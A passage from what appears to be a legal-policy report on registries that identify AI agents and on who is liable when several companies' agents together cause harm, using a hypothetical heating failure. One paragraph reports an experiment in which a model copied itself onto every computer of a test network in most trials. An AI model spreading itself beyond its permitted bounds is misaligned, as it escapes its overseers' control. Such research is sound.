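Revoking a token works only if the agent receiving it checks whether it is still valid. If A's agent saves the result of a check for an hour, it may go on accepting a revoked token for up to an hour. More frequent checks shorten this gap but make every handoff depend on the registry being online. Tokens that expire after a few minutes reduce the need for these checks, since a stolen token soon becomes useless. Revocation may also need to cover any helpers that an agent has started. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording each helper as a child entry of the agent that created it,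 so that revoking the parent's authority also ends the authority of everything below it.

A useful registry entry would name both the company that built the agent and the company that deployed it. The fault may lie in the builder's design or in the deployer's settings, so an entry that names only one company could send the victim to the wrong one.

### From a log entry to company C

Suppose A's log doesn't include C's name, only a signed receipt from copy 07 of AG-5521. The tenant's expert checks the signature on copy 07's token against the public key that the registry listed for AG-5521 on the day of the harm. C may have changed its keys since then, so the registrar has to keep the old ones with the dates they were valid. Copy 07 no longer exists, but the token still connects it to the main entry, which gives a company number. The tenant can look up that number in the companies register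 to find the legal name and address of the company to sue, and whether it has since closed or merged.

All this assumes that the tenant is allowed to see who owns AG-5521. Arbel and colleagues compare their system to a card payment, in which the shop learns that the card is valid but only the bank knows who holds it, unless a legal process forces the bank to disclose the name. They also want changes of ownership to be recorded publicly, which is hard to reconcile with keeping the owner's name private. In the registry that Blycha and colleagues propose, anyone could search by agent but not by name. The registrar would hold the owner's identity, and a company dealing with an agent would learn it from the credentials the agent presents.

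The tenant never dealt with C's agent and so never saw its credentials, but courts can help identify its owner. An American claimant can often sue an unnamed "John Doe" and then subpoena whoever knows the name, and an English court can order a third party involved in a wrong to identify the wrongdoer. But the English order requires at least an arguable wrong, which may be hard to show when every agent did what its company built it to do. A registry for this kind of harm should probably release the owner's name once a claimant proves a serious injury and the agent's involvement, without requiring proof of fault.

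Without a registry, the tenant would have to start from the web address on the agent's card. The certificate for that address may prove only that somebody controls the domain, and public records of domain registrations have mostly omitted owners' names since the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. The tenant would then have to ask the cloud provider for the name of the customer paying the bill. This might still lead to C, but it could take several court orders, possibly in more than one country.

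### Competing designs

The idea of identifying AI agents predates today's agent protocols. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and co-authors proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier and accompanying information for anyone who deals with it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and others included such identifiers in a wider set of shared systems, some of which would attribute an agent's actions to its user or another responsible party. The newer designs differ mainly in who vouches for the link between an agent and its owner.

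| Design | What the identifier leads to | Who vouches for the owner | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-corp registry | An AI-run legal entity and its human owners | A state or a body it appoints | Proposal |
| AULA | A registered AI system and the person or company answerable for it | An independent registrar | Proposal with open protocols |
| ABCD framework | A self-issued identifier, tied to a model and a human | Issuers of digital credentials | Academic model |
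| Groundmark | A domain name and the agent's operator | An identity service that discloses how it checks | Draft standards |

AULA (Autonomy Under Law Architecture), the design by Blycha and colleagues, adds legal controls to the registry. Each agent has contracts and limits in a form that software can read, and a check called a legal interlock compares every governed act with them before the agent can proceed. In the heating case, this would have helped if somebody had written a clause against taking out a building's only boiler in winter. But nobody foresees the problem in cases of emergent harm, and without such a clause the interlock would have approved all three agents' actions. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions.

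Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, reject a central registrar. They argue that operators copy and retire agents at machine speed, across platforms that don't trust each other and share no registrar. In their ABCD framework, an agent's identifier comes from its own key. A shared ledger, typically a blockchain, stores public keys and revocations, and trusted issuers sign credentials about the agent. The framework also ties the agent to a human for a limited time.

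This makes identifiers quick to create, but a self-issued identifier shows only that the same key signed two messages. Someone still has to confirm who the human is and issue a credential, so people must trust that issuer instead of a registrar. A victim who needs a name could be worse off than with a central registry, because there may be dozens of issuers to ask.

Other proposals build on the domain name system, the internet's address book. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes several. Verisign's proposal would help agents find each other and list how to connect. DNSid, from the domain company Identity Digital, is meant to keep the responsible party traceable even after a key or the domain changes hands. That would help in litigation, which often starts long after the event. Groundmark has no central registrar and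 requires its identity services to disclose how they check an operator's details. Drafts have also been submitted for the Agent Name Service, in which the domain seller GoDaddy is involved. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, held a special session on such proposals in July 2026 but had not formed a working group by September.

### What companies and governments have so far

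Companies can already buy much of the technology for identifying agents, mostly to manage their own. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines software controls on what an agent can access with optional hardware monitoring. Blycha and colleagues describe Palo Alto Networks' security product Idira, which keeps an inventory of agents, gives each one credentials for a single task and revokes them when the task ends. In both products, the organisation that deploys the agent sets the rules. These systems may give an outsider evidence of an agent's identity and access, but they don't determine who bears a loss.

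McConvey (2026) reports in *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* that industry bodies such as GLEIF are also working on ways to verify agents. GLEIF oversees a worldwide system of codes for legal entities, which banks already use to identify the companies they trade with. Linking agents to those codes would probably be quicker than building a new company database.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on voluntary standards for AI agents. In February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity. NIST's cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents. Otsuka and colleagues found in April that the paper named five areas to work on but gave no guidance on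 implementation. NIST has since started a series of posts on the subject, with Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) in August and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October. The government also has trouble identifying its own agents. In August the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

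As of April the US had no federal law on AI identity, according to Otsuka and colleagues. The EU has a narrow registration duty. Articles 49 and 71 of the AI Act require providers of most listed high-risk systems to register themselves and the system in an EU database before putting it on the market. Blycha and colleagues think most agents probably fall outside this duty. C's agent probably would too. The database also describes products and doesn't hold the keys of running agents, so it couldn't be used to match a signature in a log to a company.

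*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) lists China's algorithm filing regime. Since 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could shape public opinion have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launching the service. The filing connects a service to a company, but the state designed the regime to supervise online content, and it has the same limitation as the EU database for individual agents.

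A Vietnamese bill comes closer to what the tenant needs. According to Blycha and colleagues, the draft Law on Electronic Identification and Authentication, which reached the National Assembly in October 2026, would give software and digital services an electronic identity that can be linked to that of their owner or lawful manager. They say no digital identity framework already in force covers AI agents.

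Singapore is considering a similar step. On 4 November 2026, the member of parliament Tin Pei Ling argued for a national identity system for agents, as CNA's *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents* (2026) reports. The minister Jasmin Lau replied that the government was developing safeguards and standards with industry, regulators and international partners, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026). A November 2026 report in the newspaper Tamil Murasu adds that Singapore is exploring whether the domain name system could help track AI.

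### Agents that never register

Anyone can download an open-weight model and build an agent on it without telling anyone. Arbel and colleagues doubt that market pressure would bring enough of these agents into a registry. A company might insist on a registered agent when it chooses a supplier, but people outside the deal, like the tenant, don't get that choice. Some agents will present false credentials, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with, because checking costs money and may expose them to blame.

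They therefore want the law to require registration for any agent that takes economically significant actions, and to require any business that deals with such an agent to check that it is registered. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm. The owner of an unregistered agent might be impossible to find, but the business that dealt with it would usually be much easier to trace.

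Blycha and colleagues apply similar reasoning to agents that copy themselves. They cite an experiment by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight computers of a test network in four of five trials, although Anthropic had made the computers trivial to break into. Registration could stop the copies from buying computing power or selling their work if enough businesses refused to deal with agents without valid credentials, but it wouldn't stop the break-ins. The benefit therefore grows as a larger share of agents register, and an early scheme with few members may achieve little.

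Refusing an agent also requires a point where someone checks its credentials. A boiler controller could require them. But a grid operator cannot check the credentials of the thousand heating agents that overload the grid, because the operator only sees demand rise.

### False entries, costs and fault

A registry is only as reliable as its checks on who is registering. C could register through a shell company with no assets, and many American states don't require a limited liability company to disclose its owners. In March 2025 the US Treasury also exempted companies formed in the US from reporting their owners to the federal government. The tenant might therefore serve papers on a properly registered company without knowing who controls it. Arbel and colleagues would require A-corps to disclose their owners, with civil and criminal penalties for false credentials. Blycha and colleagues summarise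 a scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach in which full registration would also require a bond, to provide at least some money if the owner disappeared.

An entry can also become false later. Ramil and colleagues point out that someone could register an agent, build a good reputation and then secretly swap in a different model. A fingerprint of the original model stored in the registry reveals the swap only if somebody compares it with the model that is running, so the researchers also propose monitoring the agent's behaviour. A swap matters less to the tenant than a false owner, since C would still answer for AG-5521. It would matter more to an expert who needed the right model to replay the run.

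Stolen keys are harder to deal with. Under the A-corp proposal, any act with a valid signature counts as the A-corp's own, even if one of its agents exceeded its authority. This gives owners a strong reason to protect their keys, and victims don't have to argue about who was in control. But a small builder could lose everything to a theft it took reasonable care to prevent.

Registration costs would also burden small builders most. Arbel and colleagues think a modest cost is useful because it discourages companies from creating a new A-corp for every copy of an agent. A fee per company, with free entries for copies, would keep much of that benefit without charging start-ups for each copy. Werbach's scheme has tiers, starting with a basic registration that gives the agent only an identifier. Arbel and colleagues also consider limiting the duty to register to high-risk fields such as finance,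 healthcare and critical infrastructure. That would spare many small firms, but it might also exclude the agent that manages one building's boiler.

Even a perfect registry would only help the tenant find out whom to ask. In the heating case, every credential would have been valid and each agent would have stayed within its permissions. The search would return companies A, B and C, each with an address for legal papers, but nothing in B's entry would show that its agent had only reported a correct price.

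## Finding fault when every agent worked as designed

Once the tenant knows the legal names of A, B and C, they can try to make one of the companies, or the landlord, pay. To do that, they usually have to show that somebody was careless or that a product was defective, not just that the company or landlord took part in the chain of events. Neither is obvious when all three agents met their specifications. But the companies wrote those specifications, so a court can ask whether a specification was itself careless or unsafe.

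### Who answers for an agent's acts

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In California, A therefore could not argue as a defence that its software brought in C's agent without anyone at the company deciding to do so. The bill's official analysis, the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), describes the bill as largely pre-emptive, since no court had yet tested the defence.

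Defendants keep all their other defences, and can still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The trade group TechNet objected that the bill would create strict liability, which looks wrong given what defendants can still argue. Its objection that the bill doesn't show courts how to weigh fault when several companies are involved is stronger. A can't blame its own agent's autonomy, but it can blame C for its crude test of whether a boiler is idle. C can blame A for sending a reading without an explanation, and both can say that the landlord should have noticed the cold.

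Srinivasan points out that AB 316 doesn't specify which company loses the defence when three companies' systems interact. Under the bill's wording, all three probably do, because each developed or used AI that the tenant would say caused the harm. This gives the tenant only limited help, because losing the defence doesn't prove that any company was careless.

English law reaches a similar result without a statute. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on harm caused by AI. It isn't binding, but courts will probably take it seriously. The statement's central view on autonomy, quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), is that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

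The taskforce also concludes that an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot be liable. Vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for an employee's wrongs, requires a wrongdoer who could themselves be liable, as Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) explain in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement*. The landlord therefore can't be vicariously liable for A's agent, although a company can be vicariously liable for an employee who uses an agent carelessly.

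Some duties, however, stay with whoever owes them, even if someone else does the work. The taskforce gives the example of a hospital trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer, though it can ask the developer to contribute. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) adds that the trust is liable even if it wasn't negligent in allowing the AI to be used.

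The tenant would like to argue that the landlord, like the hospital, had a duty it could not delegate. That may be difficult in England, where such duties are rare. The leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), concerned a schoolgirl who suffered a brain injury in a swimming lesson run by an outside contractor, and the Supreme Court had mainly dependent people in mind, such as pupils, patients and prisoners. However, section 11 of the Landlord and Tenant Act 1985 already requires most English landlords to keep the heating in working order. California is more generous to tenants. In *Srithong v. Total Investment Co.* (1994), an appeal court there held a landlord liable for a roofing contractor's negligence because the landlord could not delegate its duty to keep the premises safe.

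But the contractor in *Srithong* was negligent, and the taskforce's diagnostic tool is defective. If nobody was negligent and no agent was defective, a court would have to decide whether the landlord had guaranteed a warm building or only that whoever ran the heating would take reasonable care. *Woodland* supports the second reading, under which the tenant would again have to find fault in A or C.

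### Quoine v B2C2

The closest judgment on different parties' programs all working as designed is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the orders that kept its market active. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched outside prices, so the program stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Over six days the exchange ran low on orders. Its software then calculated that two traders who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay, and bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

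That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program normally set its prices using the other orders on the exchange. When there were too few, the program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, although the market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, the two traders paid 3,092.5 bitcoin for ether worth about 12.4 bitcoin.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the traders had made a mistake about the price. Four of the five judges sided with B2C2. They found no mistake about the terms, since the programs "had acted exactly as they had been programmed to act". Even if there had been one, it would have mattered only if B2C2 had known about it. To decide that, the court asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the fallback price,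 and whether he set out to exploit this. The judges accepted that he had mainly wanted to keep his software running and protect his firm. To know of the mistake, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events".

Lord Mance dissented. He reasoned that any human trader who saw the trades would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong. B2C2's programmer did know the next morning, when he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades, because it could still do so easily and without harming any third party's interests.

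*Quoine* is a contract case, and the majority confined its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. Agents built on language models often don't. But the court's focus on what a person behind the software knew or should have known could also apply to negligence, as could its decision to count anything that person learned before the trades took place. If C's support staff had already heard of two buildings going cold in this way and had left the agent running, C would be much easier to fault than if the heating case were the first. The loss in *Quoine* also began with a person forgetting an update, and nobody made a similar mistake in the heating case.

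### Negligence

A negligence claim in California requires a duty of care as well as carelessness and causation. Whether C owed the tenant that duty depends largely on how the court describes what went wrong. C will describe it narrowly, as a chain of events that began with another company's price signal, and argue that nobody could have foreseen the whole chain. The tenant will say that C's agent shut down a building's only boiler in winter because of one low reading.

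Courts generally require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. This favours the tenant. The judges in *Quoine* likewise asked only about the type of mistake, remarking that programmers are not expected to be prophets.

In its analysis of AB 316, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) warns that learning systems can behave in ways their developers don't foresee, which makes foreseeability and blame hard to apply. The problem here is slightly different because C's agent did exactly what C intended, but C failed to foresee how someone else's agent would behave.

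Each defendant could have foreseen something different:

| Defendant | What it could have foreseen | What it could have done | Its best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Other agents will act on the readings its agent sends | Send the reason for a low load; alert a person if a call for heat fails | It couldn't see C's rule about loads under 10% |
| B | Customers' agents will cut energy use when prices rise | Very little | The price was correct |
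| C | A boiler can run low without being idle | Check the weather, or ask before shutting down a boiler in winter | A low load usually does mean an idle boiler |
| Landlord | Tenants depend on the boiler | Fit a temperature alarm and name someone to respond | It relied on a specialist product |

The tenant can hardly argue that the companies should have tested every combination of agents. A marketplace that lists 1,000 agents has 166,167,000 possible groups of three, and builders change their agents all the time. But C could have tested its agent without A's, on a simulated boiler that some other controller had turned down to save money, which is an ordinary thing for a controller to do. It would have been simpler still to require a person's approval before C's agent could shut down heating in freezing weather, and that limit would have applied whichever other agents were involved.

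American courts sometimes weigh such precautions with the Learned Hand test, named after the judge who proposed it. A defendant is negligent if it left out a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could expect to prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose an approval step would cost C $50 per building each winter, and that without it an injury like the tenant's would occur in 1 building in 10,000. The expected harm is $900,000 / 10,000 = $90 per building, which is more than the $50 precaution, so C was negligent. If the probability is instead 1 in 50,000, the expected harm falls to $18 and C was not negligent.

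The answer depends on *P*, which C may have no good way to estimate. *P* depends on how often C's agent meets agents that turn boilers down, and A2A allows those agents to hide how they work. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, accepts that AI's opacity and unpredictability make this test harder to apply. A court might respond that a company that can't estimate a danger should keep its agent away from it, at least where people could be hurt.

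C therefore looks the most exposed, followed by A. A's agent detected that its call for heat had failed. If it only logged the failure, the tenant can argue that A should have designed it to alert somebody, and that argument doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing C's behaviour. The landlord is exposed for a similar reason, because a cheap thermometer would have given a warning whatever the cause of the cold. Mishcon de Reya expects professional guidance, such as that of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, to influence what courts regard as reasonable use of AI.

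B and the developers of the underlying models have a good chance of avoiding liability altogether. The taskforce thinks that developers of general-purpose models will usually be less likely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, and nothing in the heating case suggests that a model failed.

### Product defects in the United States

American product liability law recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and the maker is strictly liable for such defects. A design defect usually means that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The third kind is a missing or inadequate warning.

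Agents that met their specifications have, almost by definition, no manufacturing defect. Herbosch notes that harmful AI outputs usually count as design defects, so the tenant would have to make much the same argument as in negligence. He would treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, making developers strictly liable for it. This could help many victims of AI, but probably not the tenant, because each agent worked as its builder intended.

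The tenant could also argue that C should have warned customers that its agent treats a load under 10% as a sign of an idle boiler. The natural place for this warning is the agent's card. But A's agent reads the card, and the law on warnings developed for human readers, who can take care once they know of a danger. A court would have to decide whether warning A's agent counts as warning A or the landlord.

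The component parts doctrine applies when harm involves several companies' products. It is usually stated as in section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. The seller of a component is liable if the component itself is defective. The seller is also liable if it substantially took part in integrating the component into the finished product, the integration made that product defective, and the defect caused the harm. Otherwise, a victim has to seek compensation from the company that assembled the product.

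This would largely protect B and C if a court found nothing wrong with their agents on their own. Neither company helped design A's agent or knew that it would call on them. The tenant would then have to show that A was the assembler. Srinivasan explains that this is awkward because the doctrine assumes fixed components that someone chose in advance, but A's agent chose its partners during the job. A never specified B or C, and the "product" existed for a single job.

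A would argue that it sold one agent and is no more responsible for other companies' agents than for the boiler. The tenant would answer that A designed the procedure for choosing partners and sold the landlord a complete heating service. The tenant's argument seems stronger, because only A could set rules about which agents its own agent may recruit and what it must ask them first, but a court that accepted it would be extending the doctrine.

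There is some precedent for holding a company liable when another company supplies the dangerous part. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered equipment that needed asbestos parts made by other companies. It held that a maker must warn users if its product requires a part, the maker has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and the maker has no reason to think users will realise this. The ruling covers only maritime cases. A's agent could have heated the building without a maintenance agent, so A would also argue that its product didn't require one.

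### Product defects in the European Union

The tenant would do better under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the 1985 product liability rules. The directive counts software as a product and makes the manufacturer of a defective product strictly liable.

The new rules apply to products first placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording, "after 9 December", left products launched on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones, until a correction in May 2026 changed the date. An agent launched before 9 December 2026 stays under the old rules, at least until an update changes it enough to make it legally a new product.

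Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany published a draft of its new product liability act in September 2025. If a country misses the deadline, the tenant generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company, but national courts must still interpret their existing law in line with it as far as they can.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An agent can meet its specification and still fail this test. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the reasonably foreseeable effect on a product of other products that people can expect to be used with it, including through interconnection (Article 7(2)(d)). This circumstance closely fits the heating case.

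C's agent depends on readings from other systems, so C should expect some of those systems to turn boilers down for unrelated reasons. A designed its agent to recruit others, so A should have expected other agents to be involved. Because A knew that its agent would work with products A hadn't seen, the run-time selection that makes A's role uncertain under the American doctrine may count against A in Europe. B is again the least exposed, because its price was right and no other agent affected its agent's behavior.

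A may also be liable for a defect in C's agent. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component integrated into or connected to its product within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), a connection is within A's control if A makes it, or authorises or consents to another party making it. Components include connected digital services without which the product couldn't perform one of its functions. B's price feed might qualify if A's agent can't save money without it.

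Whether A consented to the connection with C is less clear. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent merely by making a connection technically possible. A would argue that it did only that. But A's software selected C's agent and opened the connection, which looks more like A making the connection itself. The directive doesn't mention products that choose their own components, so the courts will have to settle this.

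C could still try to prove that the defect lay in the design of A's product, which incorporated C's agent (Article 11(1)(f)), though this wouldn't help if C's own agent was unsafe. A or C could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This would be hard to prove, because a company's own ignorance isn't enough and a simulation with a turned-down boiler would probably have revealed the problem. Some member states may not allow this defence.

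The landlord is unlikely to be liable under the directive, since it only used the product. If C were outside the EU, the tenant could also claim against C's importer or its authorised representative in the EU. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, so the directive wouldn't cover a hobbyist's open-source maintenance agent.

### Disclosure and presumptions

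The directive also helps the tenant get evidence. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require a company to present technical material in an understandable form, which would help with a trace thousands of lines long. With the boiler's log and a medical report, the tenant could probably get the court to order C to disclose its 10% rule.

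The tenant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Article 10 provides presumptions:

- A court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it should, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use.
- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically fits the defect.
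- It presumes either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that the missing element is likely.

A defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. In the heating case, a full trace would weaken the last one, because the more clearly the logs show what happened, the harder it is for the tenant to argue that proof is excessively difficult. This is so even though the logs show three agents working as designed. The "obvious malfunction" rule is also hard for the tenant to use. The heating plainly malfunctioned, but the tenant must show a malfunction in a particular product. The first presumption is more useful, because a company that refuses to hand over its logs risks a finding that its agent was defective.

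These rules won't apply in England, since the UK has left the EU. According to Freshfields, the taskforce thinks strict product liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 will mostly apply only where AI is part of a physical product. Otherwise, if nobody was at fault, the victim bears the loss. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms for England and Wales, is reviewing whether product liability should cover software.

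### Inferring fault from the accident

An older common-law doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), can help a claimant who can't tell what went wrong by letting a court infer negligence from the accident itself. Traditionally, the accident must be of a kind that doesn't ordinarily happen unless someone is negligent, the defendant must have had exclusive control of whatever caused it, and the claimant must not have contributed to it.

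In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), California's Supreme Court applied this to a group. Joseph Ybarra woke from an appendix operation with shoulder pain that developed into paralysis. He had been unconscious, so he couldn't say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. The court held that everyone who had control over his body, or over the instruments that might have injured him, had to explain their conduct. At the retrial, those who had treated him testified that they had seen nothing to explain the injury. The judge found them liable anyway, and an appeal court upheld the judgment in 1949.

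The tenant's lawyers would like to put A, B, C and the landlord in the same position as Ybarra's defendants. But Ybarra was injured in a healthy part of his body far from the operation, which strongly suggested that somebody had been careless. A cold building is weaker evidence of carelessness if agents can combine to shut down a boiler without anyone's negligence, so emergent harm tends to fail the first condition.

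Another difference is that the hospital staff had all taken Ybarra into their care, while B and C had never heard of the tenant. Courts have mostly kept *Ybarra* to medical cases and others with a similar relationship between defendant and victim. In *Fireman's Fund American Insurance Cos. v. Knobbe* (1977), Nevada's Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to two couples after a hotel fire apparently started by a cigarette, because the hotel's insurers couldn't show which of the four people was responsible.

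The doctrine may still work against the landlord alone, which controlled the building and had taken on a duty to the tenant. Against the companies, the doctrine would mainly be useful for forcing them to explain themselves, and modern disclosure rules already do much of that. If the explanations show that three sensible designs happened to clash, there is little basis for inferring negligence.

### Why the café probably gets nothing

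The café has the same evidence as the tenant, but its loss is purely financial. Under the economic loss rule, American courts generally don't allow negligence claims for such losses between parties with no contract. In the classic Supreme Court case, *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a ship's propeller, and the firm that had chartered the ship could not recover for the time it lost. In *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods v. Finlandia Center* (2001), New York's highest court rejected claims by businesses that lost trade after part of an office building collapsed and the city closed nearby streets. Courts mainly worry that one accident can cost an almost unlimited number of businesses money. Product liability is similarly limited to injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself.

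The café has its best chance in California. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), a county hired a contractor to work on the heating and air conditioning in premises it rented to an airport restaurant. The contractor finished late and the restaurant lost business. The state's Supreme Court allowed the restaurant to sue the contractor, because the work was meant to affect the restaurant and the loss was foreseeable. A's agent was also there to heat the café, so a similar claim against A is at least arguable. A claim against C is weaker, and B has no real connection to the café.

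The same court has since shown that the exception is narrow. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), it refused to let local businesses recover the income they lost when a gas leak drove thousands of residents from their homes. Even under *J'Aire*, the café would have to prove that A was negligent.

In Europe, the directive rules out the café's claim for two reasons. It compensates only natural persons, and the café is probably a company. Even if one person owned it directly, compensation requires an injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, or the loss of non-professional data. Lost trade alone doesn't qualify. The directive leaves national law on fault in place, and some countries allow broader claims. French law, for instance, has no general bar on claims for purely financial loss. But the café would again need to show fault, so it may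 do better to look at its lease and its insurance.

### Whether existing law is enough

Scholars disagree about how much the law needs to change. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI agents mostly resemble traditional products and that tort law needs targeted changes rather than a new system. He argues on economic grounds that the developer should usually be liable because it can reduce the risk most cheaply and spread the cost through its prices. In his view, users should bear more responsibility when they understand a tool's risks and rely on it anyway. He also worries that too much liability would discourage products whose benefits go largely to society.

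Much of the law in this chapter supports Herbosch. Negligence law can cover a careless specification, and Article 7(2)(d) directly addresses interconnected products. But his examples involve one developer and one user, such as a doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool. With three developers, it is harder to identify the one that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. In the heating case, A could have sent the reason for the low load, and C could have asked for it. Either step would have cost little, and each company could reasonably expect the other to act.

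Srinivasan thinks the law's focus on a single agent leaves a gap, and wants legislators to specify how to assign liability when agents combine without a person's authorisation. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. Tschider, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, goes further and argues that problems in negligence and product liability, including contracts that limit liability, make victims of AI less likely to recover anything.

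The heating case suggests that the gap is real but smaller than it first appears. The tenant has a decent claim against C, a plausible one against A and perhaps another against the landlord, because each left out a simple precaution. If everyone had taken every reasonable precaution and the building had still gone cold, the tenant would probably lose in negligence. They might still win under the directive, where the test is what safety people can expect. Aggregate harms are harder to deal with under either. If a thousand heating agents together overload a grid, each may be safe by itself, and the grid operator's customers would struggle to show that any one builder should have acted differently.

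American courts may eventually get more guidance. In October 2024 the American Law Institute launched a project on civil liability for AI. Mark Geistfeld of New York University leads the drafting as the project's reporter. The project will produce principles, which recommend what the law should be, rather than a restatement, which mainly describes existing law. Such projects usually take years. A draft becomes the Institute's official position only after both its Council and its members approve it, and even then no court has to follow it.

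## Proving causation when several agents contributed

Even if the tenant persuades a court that C was careless to let its agent shut down a building's only boiler in winter, C can still argue that the building would have gone cold anyway, or that another company's agent was the real cause. The tenant has to prove causation against each defendant separately.

Lawyers divide causation into two parts. Factual causation concerns whether the defendant's wrong made a difference to what happened, and legal causation concerns whether the connection is close enough to justify liability. With several contributors, most of the difficulty lies in factual causation, where the right test depends on how the contributions combined. *Premises Liability* (2024), an official jury instruction in Massachusetts, has the judge choose between a single cause, multiple causes and, in rare cases, multiple causes that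 were each sufficient. A court dealing with several companies' agents needs a longer list, which it could work through for each defendant:

1. Replace the defendant's careless conduct with careful conduct. If the harm would probably not have happened, the carelessness was a but-for cause, and the court can go to step 5.
2. If the harm would have happened anyway, check whether the defendant's contribution was enough to cause it alone. If so, use the rule for merged fires.
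3. If it was not enough alone, check whether it belonged to a group of contributions that was. If so, use the sufficient-set test or, in England, material contribution.
4. If nobody can tell whose conduct did the harm, find out why. Courts have made separate exceptions for a few careless defendants (*Summers*), for a whole industry that sold the same defective product (*Sindell*) and for a gap in scientific knowledge (*Fairchild*).
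5. Check whether a later event broke the chain between the defendant's conduct and the harm.

### Every contribution was necessary

An act is a but-for cause if the harm would not have happened without it. A harm can have any number of such causes, as the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court explained in *Doull v. Foster* (2021). In 2011, a nurse practitioner attributed Laura Doull's shortness of breath to asthma and allergies and missed the blood clots in her lungs. Doull died in 2015. The jury found the nurse negligent but decided that her negligence had not caused the harm. An expert for the defence had testified that the disease was already months old and that an earlier diagnosis would have changed nothing.

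Doull's family wanted the jury to use a looser test, which asks whether the negligence was a "substantial contributing factor". The court refused and dropped that test for most negligence cases, because it lets jurors blame a serious mistake without asking whether it made any difference. Two of the five judges agreed with the result but wanted to keep the test when a harm has several causes. California still uses the phrase "substantial factor", but its standard jury instruction normally excludes conduct if the same harm would have happened without it.

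In the heating case, each agent's actions were a but-for cause of the cold. But *Doull* shows that the tenant must prove more than this. The court has to imagine the day without the carelessness, rather than without the agent. An expert replaying the day should therefore replace the agent's step with what a careful company would have arranged, instead of just deleting it.

| Defendant | Careful conduct to substitute | Would the tenant have stayed warm? |
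|---|---|---|
| C | Require a person's approval before shutting down heating in winter | Probably, if that person knew it was freezing |
| A | Send the reason for the low load | Only if C's agent would have used it |
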